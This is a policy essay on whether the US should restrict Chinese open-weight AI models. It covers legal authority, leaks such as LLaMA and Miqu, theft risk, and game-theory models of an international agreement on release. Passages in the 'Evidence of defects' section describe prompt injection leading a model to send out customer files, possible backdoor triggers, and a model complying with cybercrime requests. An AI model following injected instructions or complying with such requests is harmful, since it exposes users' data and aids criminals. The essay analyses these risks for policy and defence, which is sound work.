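Sanctions and ICTS rules both rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. In 1988 Congress barred the president from using this power to regulate, even indirectly, the import of informational materials such as books and films, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to materials in any format. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, thinks downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of information.

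The first Trump administration ran into this exemption in 2020, when it tried to ban TikTok under the same law. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the app carried exempt material such as videos. President Biden withdrew the orders before an appeals court could decide the question. Weights are harder to classify than videos because a published file of numbers looks like information, but people download it to run it, much as they would a machine. However a court classified weights, the exemption would do little to protect a hosting business, because it sells a service under a contract.

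Congress can get around the exemption by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because the app let a company under Chinese control collect data on some 170 million Americans. That reasoning would support a law against DeepSeek's app, but Congress would need a different justification to ban self-hosted weights, which send DeepSeek nothing. According to Just Security, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing any Chinese model, including open ones, after DeepSeek's rise, but Congress has not enacted it.

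The Just Security essay against a ban suggests that companies with complaints about distillation go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. This would do little to stop downloads of model weights, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's authority covers physical articles and not electronic transmissions.

### Whether weights are speech

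*Banning What Beats Us* (PolisPandit, 2026) treats the encryption fight of the 1990s as the closest precedent, but the appeals court that ruled in that fight that source code was protected speech later withdrew its opinion. Two later decisions from other appeals courts still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

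Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because nobody can read them. But researchers study and discuss them, and Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. A ban that officials justified by a model's Communist Party talking points would conflict with that decision, while a ban justified by the model's ability to build cyberattacks would be easier to defend.

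### Evidence of defects

CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* summarises several of their findings. One DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with cybercrime, such as taking over a webcam or cheating people through fake romances. Similar American models refused almost every such request. Barring a bank from using the model to sort complaints would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the bank would not make such requests and the restriction would not stop criminals who do.

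Chinese models have also proved unusually susceptible to prompt injection, which is a problem for ordinary companies. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. If the model has access to customer files, it may send them to the attacker.

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a topic that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of its programs normally had such a flaw, for example, the share could rise to 30%. This might be a side effect of training the model to be politically compliant. It isn't evidence that DeepSeek intended to sabotage anyone's code, and most business software has nothing to do with those topics.

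CAISI found that the models agree more strongly with Party positions with each new release, in both English and Mandarin. That matters for a search engine or a homework helper, but hardly for a tool that takes inventory. Allegations about data are narrower still, because they apply only to people who use DeepSeek's service. The House Select Committee on China concluded in an earlier investigation that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a designated military company.

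The remaining fear is a deliberate backdoor, which would make the model misbehave in response to a secret trigger. None of these findings shows that one exists. The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect such differences in behaviour. In a second column, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the report's account of specific risks "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have problems that are hard to detect. He is right about the evidence, though a company might reasonably worry more about a hidden trigger when the developer answers to Beijing.

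Companies can reduce some of these risks without a ban. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. It also checks that the model's files match the published ones and accepts only formats that can't carry hidden programs. These precautions limit the damage from prompt injection and tampered files, but they would not reveal a trigger the developer had trained into the original weights.

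### What a ban would change

Restrictions on law-abiding companies would work best against dependence on Chinese models. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption gives Beijing leverage even if no one there acts to exploit it (CNAS, 2026). The House chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks years after the first warnings. They say replacing an AI model can take months of work.

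The comparison with network equipment overstates the supplier's power. A network operator relies on its supplier for repairs and updates, but Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi on an American server. It can, however, stop publishing new versions or charge more for them. An American company that had built its product on Kimi would then have to switch models or fall behind. A ban forces that switch now to avoid the chance of a worse one later. Restricting only new uses in power grids and other critical systems would provide much of the protection with less disruption, because those systems are the slowest to change.

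A ban would also move some spending to American developers. The House report says American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but that is an extreme. Global Times lists a price of $3.96 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, about five times as much. Some customers would pay the difference or choose a smaller American model, and others would drop the product they were building. American developers would gain nothing abroad, where customers could keep using Chinese models. Uren prefers the report's recommendation that the government help build competitive American open models, since companies will otherwise keep turning to China.

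The case for a ban is weakest for the models' most dangerous capabilities. The House chairmen say an American developer, which they don't name, reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and that users could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If the result holds up, Chinese open models caught up in this one skill in about five months, sooner than other accounts from late 2026 suggest.

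The chairmen also describe an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the early autumn, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The block protected government data from DeepSeek's service, but it could not stop someone else from using a DeepSeek model to attack a bank. An American ban would have the same limit. It would also have deprived Hugging Face of GLM-5.2, which the company used in July to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attack on its systems in hours instead of days.

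### Testing as the price of entry

The Just Security essay against a ban proposes making market access depend on safety instead. Every capable model, whatever its origin, would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control, and would lose that access if later tests revealed a flaw. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, to do the testing. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. Amodei, who also favours mandatory testing, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*.

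*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a similar process but expects a different result. The government would first write voluntary standards, which cloud companies and then federal buyers would adopt. The Commerce Department could later use the test results to decide which models an ICTS rule should prohibit. The essay predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing, so it offers testing mainly as a way to justify keeping them out. Its standards would also measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Including that criterion would support the Chinese complaint that safety is a pretext, and a court would be more likely to reject it than any other part of the standards if the government made them binding.

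Chinese developers might refuse to take part in testing. One reply, from the essay against a ban, is that Beijing already makes every developer submit its models for screening before offering them to the Chinese public. Refusal also matters less for open weights, because testers can download the files as soon as they are released, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They would need the developer's help only to finish testing before the release.

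Deciding what the tests should cover is harder. If CAISI tests a model as published, a pass is weak evidence of how the model will behave after users remove its safeguards. If CAISI removes them first, every open model that is good enough at hacking will fail, including American ones. The government could accept that and set a ceiling on the capability of open models in the American market, which the signatories of the industry letter would fight. Or it could exempt American models, but that would make the policy protectionist, which the essay's proposal is meant to avoid. Testers would also have to decide which of the many thousands of modified Qwen models count as new.

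Testing also takes money and political will. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that a robust testing operation would cost $60 million a year. Its author, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CEPA complains that the benchmarks in the existing voluntary review of closed models are secret, so allies can't tell what the safety criteria are or whether the administration will change them.

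Conditional access would bind the same companies as a ban and fail to stop the same attackers. Its advantage is that people outside American jurisdiction could use the test results. A hospital in Nairobi or a cloud company in Frankfurt could read that a model is easy to hijack and choose another one. Criminals could also use the reports to find the best available model for hacking and download it.

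## Deliberate release compared with leaks and theft

Market bans, safety tests and export licences all deal with models that a developer has chosen to publish or sell. Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes, because an employee or approved recipient may post them online, or a thief may copy them and publish or keep them. For a criminal, a public leak works much like a deliberate release. The two differ in how new the model is likely to be, who can lawfully use it and what could have prevented the event.

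### How LLaMA got out

Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers on 24 February 2023. According to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company considered applications case by case from academics, industrial laboratories, government bodies and civil society groups, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Approved applicants could download the weights. About a week later, somebody posted the complete weights on the anonymous forum 4chan as a torrent. Torrents let people copy files directly from each other's computers, so a company that wants to remove one has no central server to shut down.

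LLaMA was close to the best published models of the time. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks tested, DeepMind's Chinchilla on all but one and Google's PaLM on all but two. OpenAI released GPT-4 later in March, so LLaMA was near the frontier for only a couple of weeks after the leak.

People who downloaded the files could run and fine-tune the model without asking Meta, and it had few safeguards to remove. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley pointed out that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused (US Senate, 2023). The actual uses they could cite by June were modest, such as automated conversation on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, an unreliable chatbot from Stanford. Meta had meant to approve researchers like those who built Alpaca. Lawful businesses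 gained little from the leak, because having the files didn't give them a commercial licence.

Meta responded with copyright notices. On 20 March, a contractor for Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl and take action against its owner. The contractor alleged that most copies of the repository infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. On Hugging Face, a staff member called osanseviero told users about a similar demand in *Legal issue(s)* and asked both sides to explain themselves in public. None of this affected the torrent or the copies on people's own computers. Meta defended its way of sharing models with researchers, while the senators thought the leak had been predictable. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that most businesses could accept.

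### How Miqu got out

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked on or about 28 January 2024, when a user named "Miqu Dev" posted files called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers.

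The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer digits so the model would run on cheaper hardware. This reduced its accuracy somewhat, but in most early community tests Miqu still equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, according to The Decoder. It also approached GPT-4 on one benchmark. GPT-4 was ten months old by then, so even on that favourable test Miqu was well behind the newest work inside the leading companies. Another user soon posted a version converted back to the usual format, which makes further training easier.

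Mistral responded much more mildly than Meta. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the person who had posted the files "might consider attribution", and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove them. Mistral had less to lose, since it had newer models and the leak brought it attention. The copy also carried a hidden watermark, which can help a developer trace a file's source, though Mensch didn't say whether it had identified the customer.

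The Miqu leak began with a legitimate recipient of the weights, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. The risk of such a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If 200 organisations hold the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%. Anthropic avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by giving its roughly 200 partners access to a hosted model and keeping the weights.

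### What a deliberate release adds

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1 in full. R1's results were comparable to o1's on a number of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA or Miqu, companies could build on R1 immediately because its licence allowed it.

| | Deliberate release | Public leak | Secret theft |
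|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, if its government allows it | An insider, a recipient or a thief | The thief |
| Who gets the weights | Everyone | Everyone who finds a copy | The thief and chosen partners |
| Distance from the frontier | Usually months | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Code, documentation and hosting | Usually all three | Whatever came with the files | Whatever the thief took |
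| Lawful business use | Yes, within the licence | No | No |
| Visibility | Announced | Usually public within days | May stay hidden |
| What might deter it | Trade pressure, licensing, an agreement | Contracts, tracing, prosecution | Strong security, retaliation |

A thief would most want the newest closed models, so a stolen copy could be more capable than anything a Chinese company publishes. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot itself says Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it claims a lead over some of them in rebuilding software projects from scratch. A thief also avoids nearly all the cost of development. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals an American model, notes that someone with the weights can sometimes use the full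 model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

Anyone who obtains a leaked model also needs hardware that can run it. At four bits per weight, a model the size of Miqu takes up about 35 gigabytes, which a powerful personal computer can handle. Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Commercial hosts can offer a published model of that size to people without such hardware, but no reputable host would knowingly offer a stolen one. A leak of a very large model would therefore be less useful to amateurs than the LLaMA leak was, but it would still benefit a criminal group that could rent servers and conceal what it was running.

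At equal capability, a leak leaves lawful defenders worse off than a release does, because licences affect defenders more than criminals. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own hardware during the July attack because the model's licence allowed it. Elcomsoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* adds that, as a result, no attack data or exposed credentials left the company's systems. A company in the same position would take a serious legal risk if it used a leaked American model, but that risk wouldn't deter the attacker.

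A planned release can also give defenders advance warning. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were released, although Cheung and Wang report that Moonshot uploaded the files a day early. When a model is leaked, defenders may not find out until attackers have downloaded it.

Governments can put pressure on a known company that is planning a release, or bargain with the government that licenses it, but they have less influence over an unknown employee of an unknown customer. To deter leaks, a developer can mark each recipient's copy and threaten to sue, and a state can prosecute. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese officials discussed treating the leakage or theft of AI technology as an offence under China's National Security Law. Making it an offence might deter an employee at Zhipu, but it would do little to protect Anthropic's weights from a foreign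 intelligence service.

### What is known about theft since 2025

News searches turn up no confirmed theft or leak of a frontier developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest publicly reported case involved unauthorized access to a hosted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. The Next Web blamed the use of vendors' systems, rather than technical controls, to restrict access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

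No report says that these users obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still close the gap and end their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But the incident shows that unapproved people can reach a restricted model on its first day without stealing any files.

The absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none happened. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees and board that April, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), but did not tell the public because it believed the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no government ties. The hacker isn't believed to have obtained training data or algorithms, so the incident isn't an example of stolen weights, but it shows that a developer can know about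 a serious breach for more than a year before outsiders hear of it. A state that stole weights would have even less reason to disclose the theft, and the victim might never notice.

Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies attributed distillation to six China-based companies.

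### The earlier of two dates

A capability becomes publicly available on the earlier of two dates: the day a rival publishes a comparable model, or the day the original leaks. Let L be the rival's lag in months and p the chance of a leak in any one month. If p stays constant, the chance that the leak comes first is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>.

This example assumes a lag of six months, which is within the range that UK AISI measured for cyber skills. The leak rates are invented because there are too few known cases to estimate a real one. If the chance of a leak is 1% each month, the probability of no leak in six months is 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.94, so the leak comes first about 6% of the time. At 10% each month, that probability falls to 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53, and the leak comes first about 47% of the time.

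The same assumptions give the average time before the capability becomes public. If a leak can happen at any moment within a month, that average is

(1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>) / (−ln(1 − p)).

The table adds a much longer lag of 24 months, such as the two governments might bring about by agreeing to delay releases.

| Monthly chance of a leak | Rival's lag | Chance that the leak comes first | Average months until public |
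|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 6% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 6 months | 47% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 24 months | 21% | 21.3 |
| 10% | 24 months | 92% | 8.7 |

If a rival is six months behind, cutting the monthly risk of a leak or theft from 10% to 1% keeps a capability scarce for 1.4 months longer on average. Perfect security would add only another 0.2 months, because the rival's release of an equivalent ends the scarcity in month six anyway. If the rival is 24 months behind, the same cut in risk adds 12.6 months.

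An agreement on release has the opposite weakness, because it delays the rival's publication without making the original harder to steal. If it lengthened the lag from six to 24 months, it would add 15.5 months at the lower risk of a leak but only 4.3 at the higher one. Better security and an agreement would therefore each make the other more valuable.

The effect on harm is smaller than one might expect from the 47%, because a leak in month five still leaves defenders five months to prepare. If hardening halves the rate of harm every six months, as in the earlier calculation for cyber defence, a guaranteed six-month delay avoids 50% of the total harm. A 1% monthly risk of a leak lowers the expected share avoided to 49%, and a 10% monthly risk lowers it to 38%.

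*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists theft, leaks, distillation, access through intermediaries, independent development and foreign releases as separate ways for an adversary to get an adequate substitute for a withheld model. The adversary succeeds as soon as one of these routes works, and if the routes are independent, their rates add up. It is therefore risky for a company to fix only its most obvious weakness. Suppose that an employee, an early customer and an outside hacker each have a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given month. The chance of a leak within six months is about 30%, and removing one of the three routes still leaves about 22%. These figures assume that the routes are independent, which may not hold, since one careless contractor could open several at once.

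Defenders also have to finish their work before the earliest of these dates. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders have exclusive access for a year but take two years on average to put the model to use, while the adversary finds a substitute in three months on average. A given defender has about an 11% chance of being protected before either the year ends or the adversary finds a substitute. Extending the exclusive access indefinitely would barely help, because the adversary could still get the capability in other ways.

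### Secret theft by a state

A state that steals a model's weights and keeps them secret does not make the model public any sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing AI competition between great powers, treats theft by a rival superpower as concerning but suggests that publishing weights that could help people build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous. Publication gives the model to everyone, including terrorists, who are much more likely than a government to make a biological weapon. A state that steals the model has good reason to keep something so expensive from other countries and terrorists.

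The proposal also describes protecting weights from the most capable states as unrealistic, because it could take years and would require companies to isolate their staff and remove many foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The proposal instead recommends security good enough to stop well-funded terrorist organisations and employees who would release the weights on principle. One of its cheaper ideas is for companies to announce that they have hidden backdoors in their models, whether or not that is true, so that a thief could never trust a stolen copy. This would also worry paying customers, who use the same weights.

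Other researchers have focused more on protecting weights from every sort of attacker. RAND, a research organisation, warned that if AI systems improve rapidly over the next few years, adequate security will require large investments that companies need to start making well in advance. The two positions overlap a good deal in practice, since most measures that stop an ideological insider also hinder spies. They differ on whether the last and most expensive steps are worth taking.

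The argument that secret theft is less dangerous than deliberate release is persuasive for biology. Much of the fear there is about small groups that lack expertise, and a secret theft doesn't help them. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because foreign intelligence services are among the attackers the restrictions are meant to stop. A service that stole Mythos Preview in April would have had it well before any Chinese company published an equivalent, and could have used it without anyone monitoring its requests. Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could not do that to someone running a stolen copy.

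The argument also depends on the thief keeping the secret, which states sometimes fail to do. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If a state holds a stolen model, its employees and contractors could also leak it publicly. If the risk of such a leak were 2% a month, the chance of one within six months would be about 11%.

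A state could also pass the stolen model to domestic companies, which could study its design or train their own models on its output and publish the results sooner than they otherwise would have. The public would see an ordinary open release and could not easily tell that theft had contributed. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility means that the date of a rival's release may depend on the date of the theft.

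Once a state has the capability, withholding the model no longer keeps it from that state, but still keeps it from many defenders. For that situation, Commey compares the added benefits and harms of a release with safeguards. Publishing is better if the yearly gains from stronger defence and other uses exceed the yearly harm from extra misuse by opportunists, plus an annual allowance for the weights being impossible to recall. A model that mainly helps with patching software might meet this condition, but one that helps novices make pathogens probably would not, because opportunists would gain more than defenders could offset. The developer also needs to know that a theft has occurred to make this comparison. Otherwise, it may keep withholding the model from hospitals and software maintainers while the state uses its stolen copy against them.

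## The case for an agreement on open release

The futility argument can also support an agreement, because a country whose restraint achieves little has more to gain from its rival's restraint. But this holds only if each government prefers joint restraint to being the only one to publish.

### Why the least cautious developer decides

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where every resident builds the stretch of sea wall in front of his own land. A flood comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals

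S = min(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>),

where s<sub>i</sub> is the height of resident i's wall. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. A resident who builds higher than his neighbours wastes the extra bricks. But nobody can shelter behind someone else's high wall either, so people have less reason to free-ride than they do when contributions simply add up.

American caution about releasing open weights keeps a dangerous capability from spreading until a Chinese developer reaches the same capability. After that, only greater caution in China about releasing weights helps.

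The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the member who most overestimates the benefits decides, even if they all mean well and their judgements are right on average.

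Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing its model. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. An agreement that restrains two developers leaves three, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 49%.

| Developers restrained | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 49% |
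| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0% |

Each additional developer restrained lowers the chance of a release by more than the one before, from 8 points for the first to 20 for the last of the five. This is a reason to prefer agreements between governments, which can cover every company in a country at once, over pledges by single companies. These figures hold only if the developers decide independently. If all five always made the same choice, perhaps because they relied on the same test results, the chance would be 20% and restraining two of them would change nothing.

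The curse also works in reverse. If two governments could each veto a release, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless model, at least one would block it 36% of the time. An agreement that gave both sides a veto over every release would therefore stop many useful ones.

### Two games between governments

Open release can be modelled as a game in which each government decides whether its developers may publish their models. In this illustration, a government gains 3 when they do, through sales, influence and useful applications. The outcome depends on how the harm adds up, and the two simplest cases are an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, the first release does 5 units of harm to each country and a second adds none. In the prisoner's dilemma, each release adds 2 units of harm to each country.

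| Decision | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 each | 0 each |
| One publishes | −2 for the publisher, −5 for the other | 1 for the publisher, −2 for the other |
| Both publish | −2 each | −1 each |

In the assurance game, each government does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to withhold, withholding gives it 0 rather than −2. If it expects the other to publish, the harm will happen anyway, and publishing gives it −2 rather than −5. Mutual restraint and mutual release are therefore both stable, because neither government can do better by changing course alone. The futility argument fairly describes mutual release, but if the two governments could reach mutual restraint, neither would need to be threatened to maintain it.

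What they need is enough confidence in each other. If q is the chance that the other side publishes, withholding yields −5q on average and publishing yields −2, so withholding is better as long as q is below 40%. In general, with a benefit b and a harm h, the limit is

q < 1 − b/h.

If the harm were 50 instead of 5, the limit would rise to 94%, so governments can tolerate much more doubt about each other when the danger is catastrophic.

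In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by publishing, whatever the other does. Publishing yields 1 instead of 0 if the other withholds, and −1 instead of −2 if the other publishes. Both therefore publish and get −1, although both would get 0 if they withheld. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would gain by cheating, so an agreement has to reduce a violator's payoff by more than 1.

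Repetition can supply that penalty. Suppose both sides withhold until one cheats, and from then on both publish every new generation of models. The cheat gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later generation. If δ is the weight a government gives each generation relative to the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which requires a δ of at least one half. A government that thinks the next model will settle the race, or a leader who will soon leave office, may care less about the future than that.

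### Which game fits which risk

Biological weapons come closest to the assurance game. Once anyone can download a model that guides a novice through making a known pathogen, a second such model adds little, and a pandemic would reach both countries. The commercial value of including that one skill in an open model is tiny compared with the harm. A large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos Preview's, fits fairly well too. The first open model to match it would probably do most of the damage, though a smaller or cheaper one could add to the damage by reaching more attackers.

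Fraud, fake sexual images and routine hacking look more like the prisoner's dilemma. Each better or cheaper model adds some harm, and the publisher keeps the benefit while the victims are spread across the world. The same applies when developers justify each release as only a small step beyond the last. An agreement on such harms would need constant policing for modest gains, so biology and the most severe cyber capabilities are the better place to start.

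Commercial rivalry can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a country whose developers publish alone wins users the two countries would otherwise have shared, raising its benefit from 3 to 6. Publishing alone then yields 6 − 5 = 1, more than the 0 from mutual restraint. The more each government cares about whose models the rest of the world builds on, the more enforcement even an agreement on pathogens would need.

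### What an agreement could contain

The core of an agreement would be a shared capability threshold. The two governments might agree that nobody may publish a model that, after testers remove its refusals, can guide a novice through specified steps of making a pathogen. A similar rule could cover models that build working exploits for most of a set of recent browser flaws. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but the limits that American and Chinese officials have proposed were too high to cover any Chinese model as of October.

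Testing before publication would show whether a model crosses the threshold. Neither country would want to share its most sensitive biology questions, so each would probably test its own companies' models using methods the two countries had agreed on in advance. Filing a false report would be risky because the other side could download the model after its release and repeat the tests.

Developers would also give notice before publishing. Current practice varies widely, according to release dates Commey collected. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3, while Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were released the day they were announced. Notice is useful only if someone acts on it, and in the United States it could go to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July to pass AI-discovered software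 flaws to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has not yet reported how quickly fixes follow.

Models above the threshold could go to defenders first. American hospitals would hesitate to send security data to a Chinese company, and Chinese banks would hesitate to send theirs to an American one, so each government would probably run its own programme of staged access. The agreement should also specify when a restriction lapses. Commey suggests reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, users have removed a model's safeguards or promised defences do not materialise.

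### Easy to detect, impossible to reverse

Checking whether anyone has published a model is much easier than checking what happens inside a laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 types of mechanism that governments could use to verify limits on AI research. To verify a limit on publication, officials would mainly have to watch the platforms where people share models and test the models posted there.

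Some violations would still be hard to prove. Testers can disagree about how capable a model is. A government could also let a company post its weights anonymously and call it a leak, and the truth might take months to emerge. The agreement would therefore need to require both sides to protect models above the threshold, so that a leak counts as a breach whoever caused it.

The harder problem is what to do after a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with much wider aims, proposes diplomacy and economic sanctions against a rogue developer before anything harsher. Sanctions can deter the next violation, but they can't take back a file that thousands of people have copied. Deterrence is still valuable for models that help with fraud or routine hacking, because each release adds a little harm. But a single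 release of a model that helps make pathogens may be enough to cause severe harm, so the agreement has to rely mainly on notice and testing before publication.

### What CoCom achieved and cost

The United States and its allies jointly controlled technology exports for most of the Cold War. In 1949, they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as an informal arrangement whose members, including most of NATO and Japan, negotiated lists of banned technologies in Paris. The lists included computers, telecommunications and metalworking machinery. CoCom lasted until 1994.

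The restrictions on electronics exports probably slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and soon afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the gap to the Soviet economy being bad at absorbing and spreading foreign technology, a weakness China's economy doesn't have.

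The controls also strained the alliance. The lists of restricted goods grew as American officials tried to weaken the whole Soviet economy, and the longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat. Washington then applied its own rules to firms in allied countries, which caused political crises. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the advanced machinery to make them.

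A joint limit on open release can survive far fewer defections than CoCom did, because a company that publishes weights supplies everybody, whereas Toshiba's and Kongsberg's breach helped one navy. The growth of CoCom's control lists is a reason to keep any limit on release narrow and hard to extend.

CoCom is a poor model in another respect, because it was an agreement among allies against a rival. The United States, Europe and Japan could make a similar agreement on open weights, and Moonshot would still be free to publish. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in restricting sales of nuclear technology, because neither wanted more nuclear powers.

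Including rivals has its own problems. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participants, including Russia but not China, and each decides for itself what to export. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Few proposals specifically address an American-Chinese limit on open weights. Loke and Casper's proposal for a bilateral working group comes closest. Brookings suggests that the two governments exchange information about risks first and leave release restrictions for later.

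*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for testing. Like the proposals to make testing a condition of entry to the American market, it would cover every model, including open Chinese ones. A neutral technical body would set the standards, and the United States could enforce them by barring cloud companies, GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that had not passed. China could extend its existing content reviews to safety or rely on the American certificates.

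His scheme has the advantage of not needing Beijing's consent to start, but its American half is a market restriction, so Moonshot could fail the tests and still publish on a Chinese platform. The scheme would limit release only if Beijing required the same certificate before publication.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for controlling the hardware that runs open models rather than the models. Chips would report large training jobs and limit the computing power available to jobs that nobody had vouched for. An institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. Unlike any release rule, this would reach models that people had already downloaded. But older chips lack these features, small models run on ordinary computers, and China is working to replace American chips with its own. The system seems unlikely to be ready in time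 for the next few generations of models.

Amodei proposed a more gradual approach when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he suggested starting with small commitments every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. A ban on use would not stop anyone from publishing a model that makes the prohibited use easier, so it would also need a release threshold.

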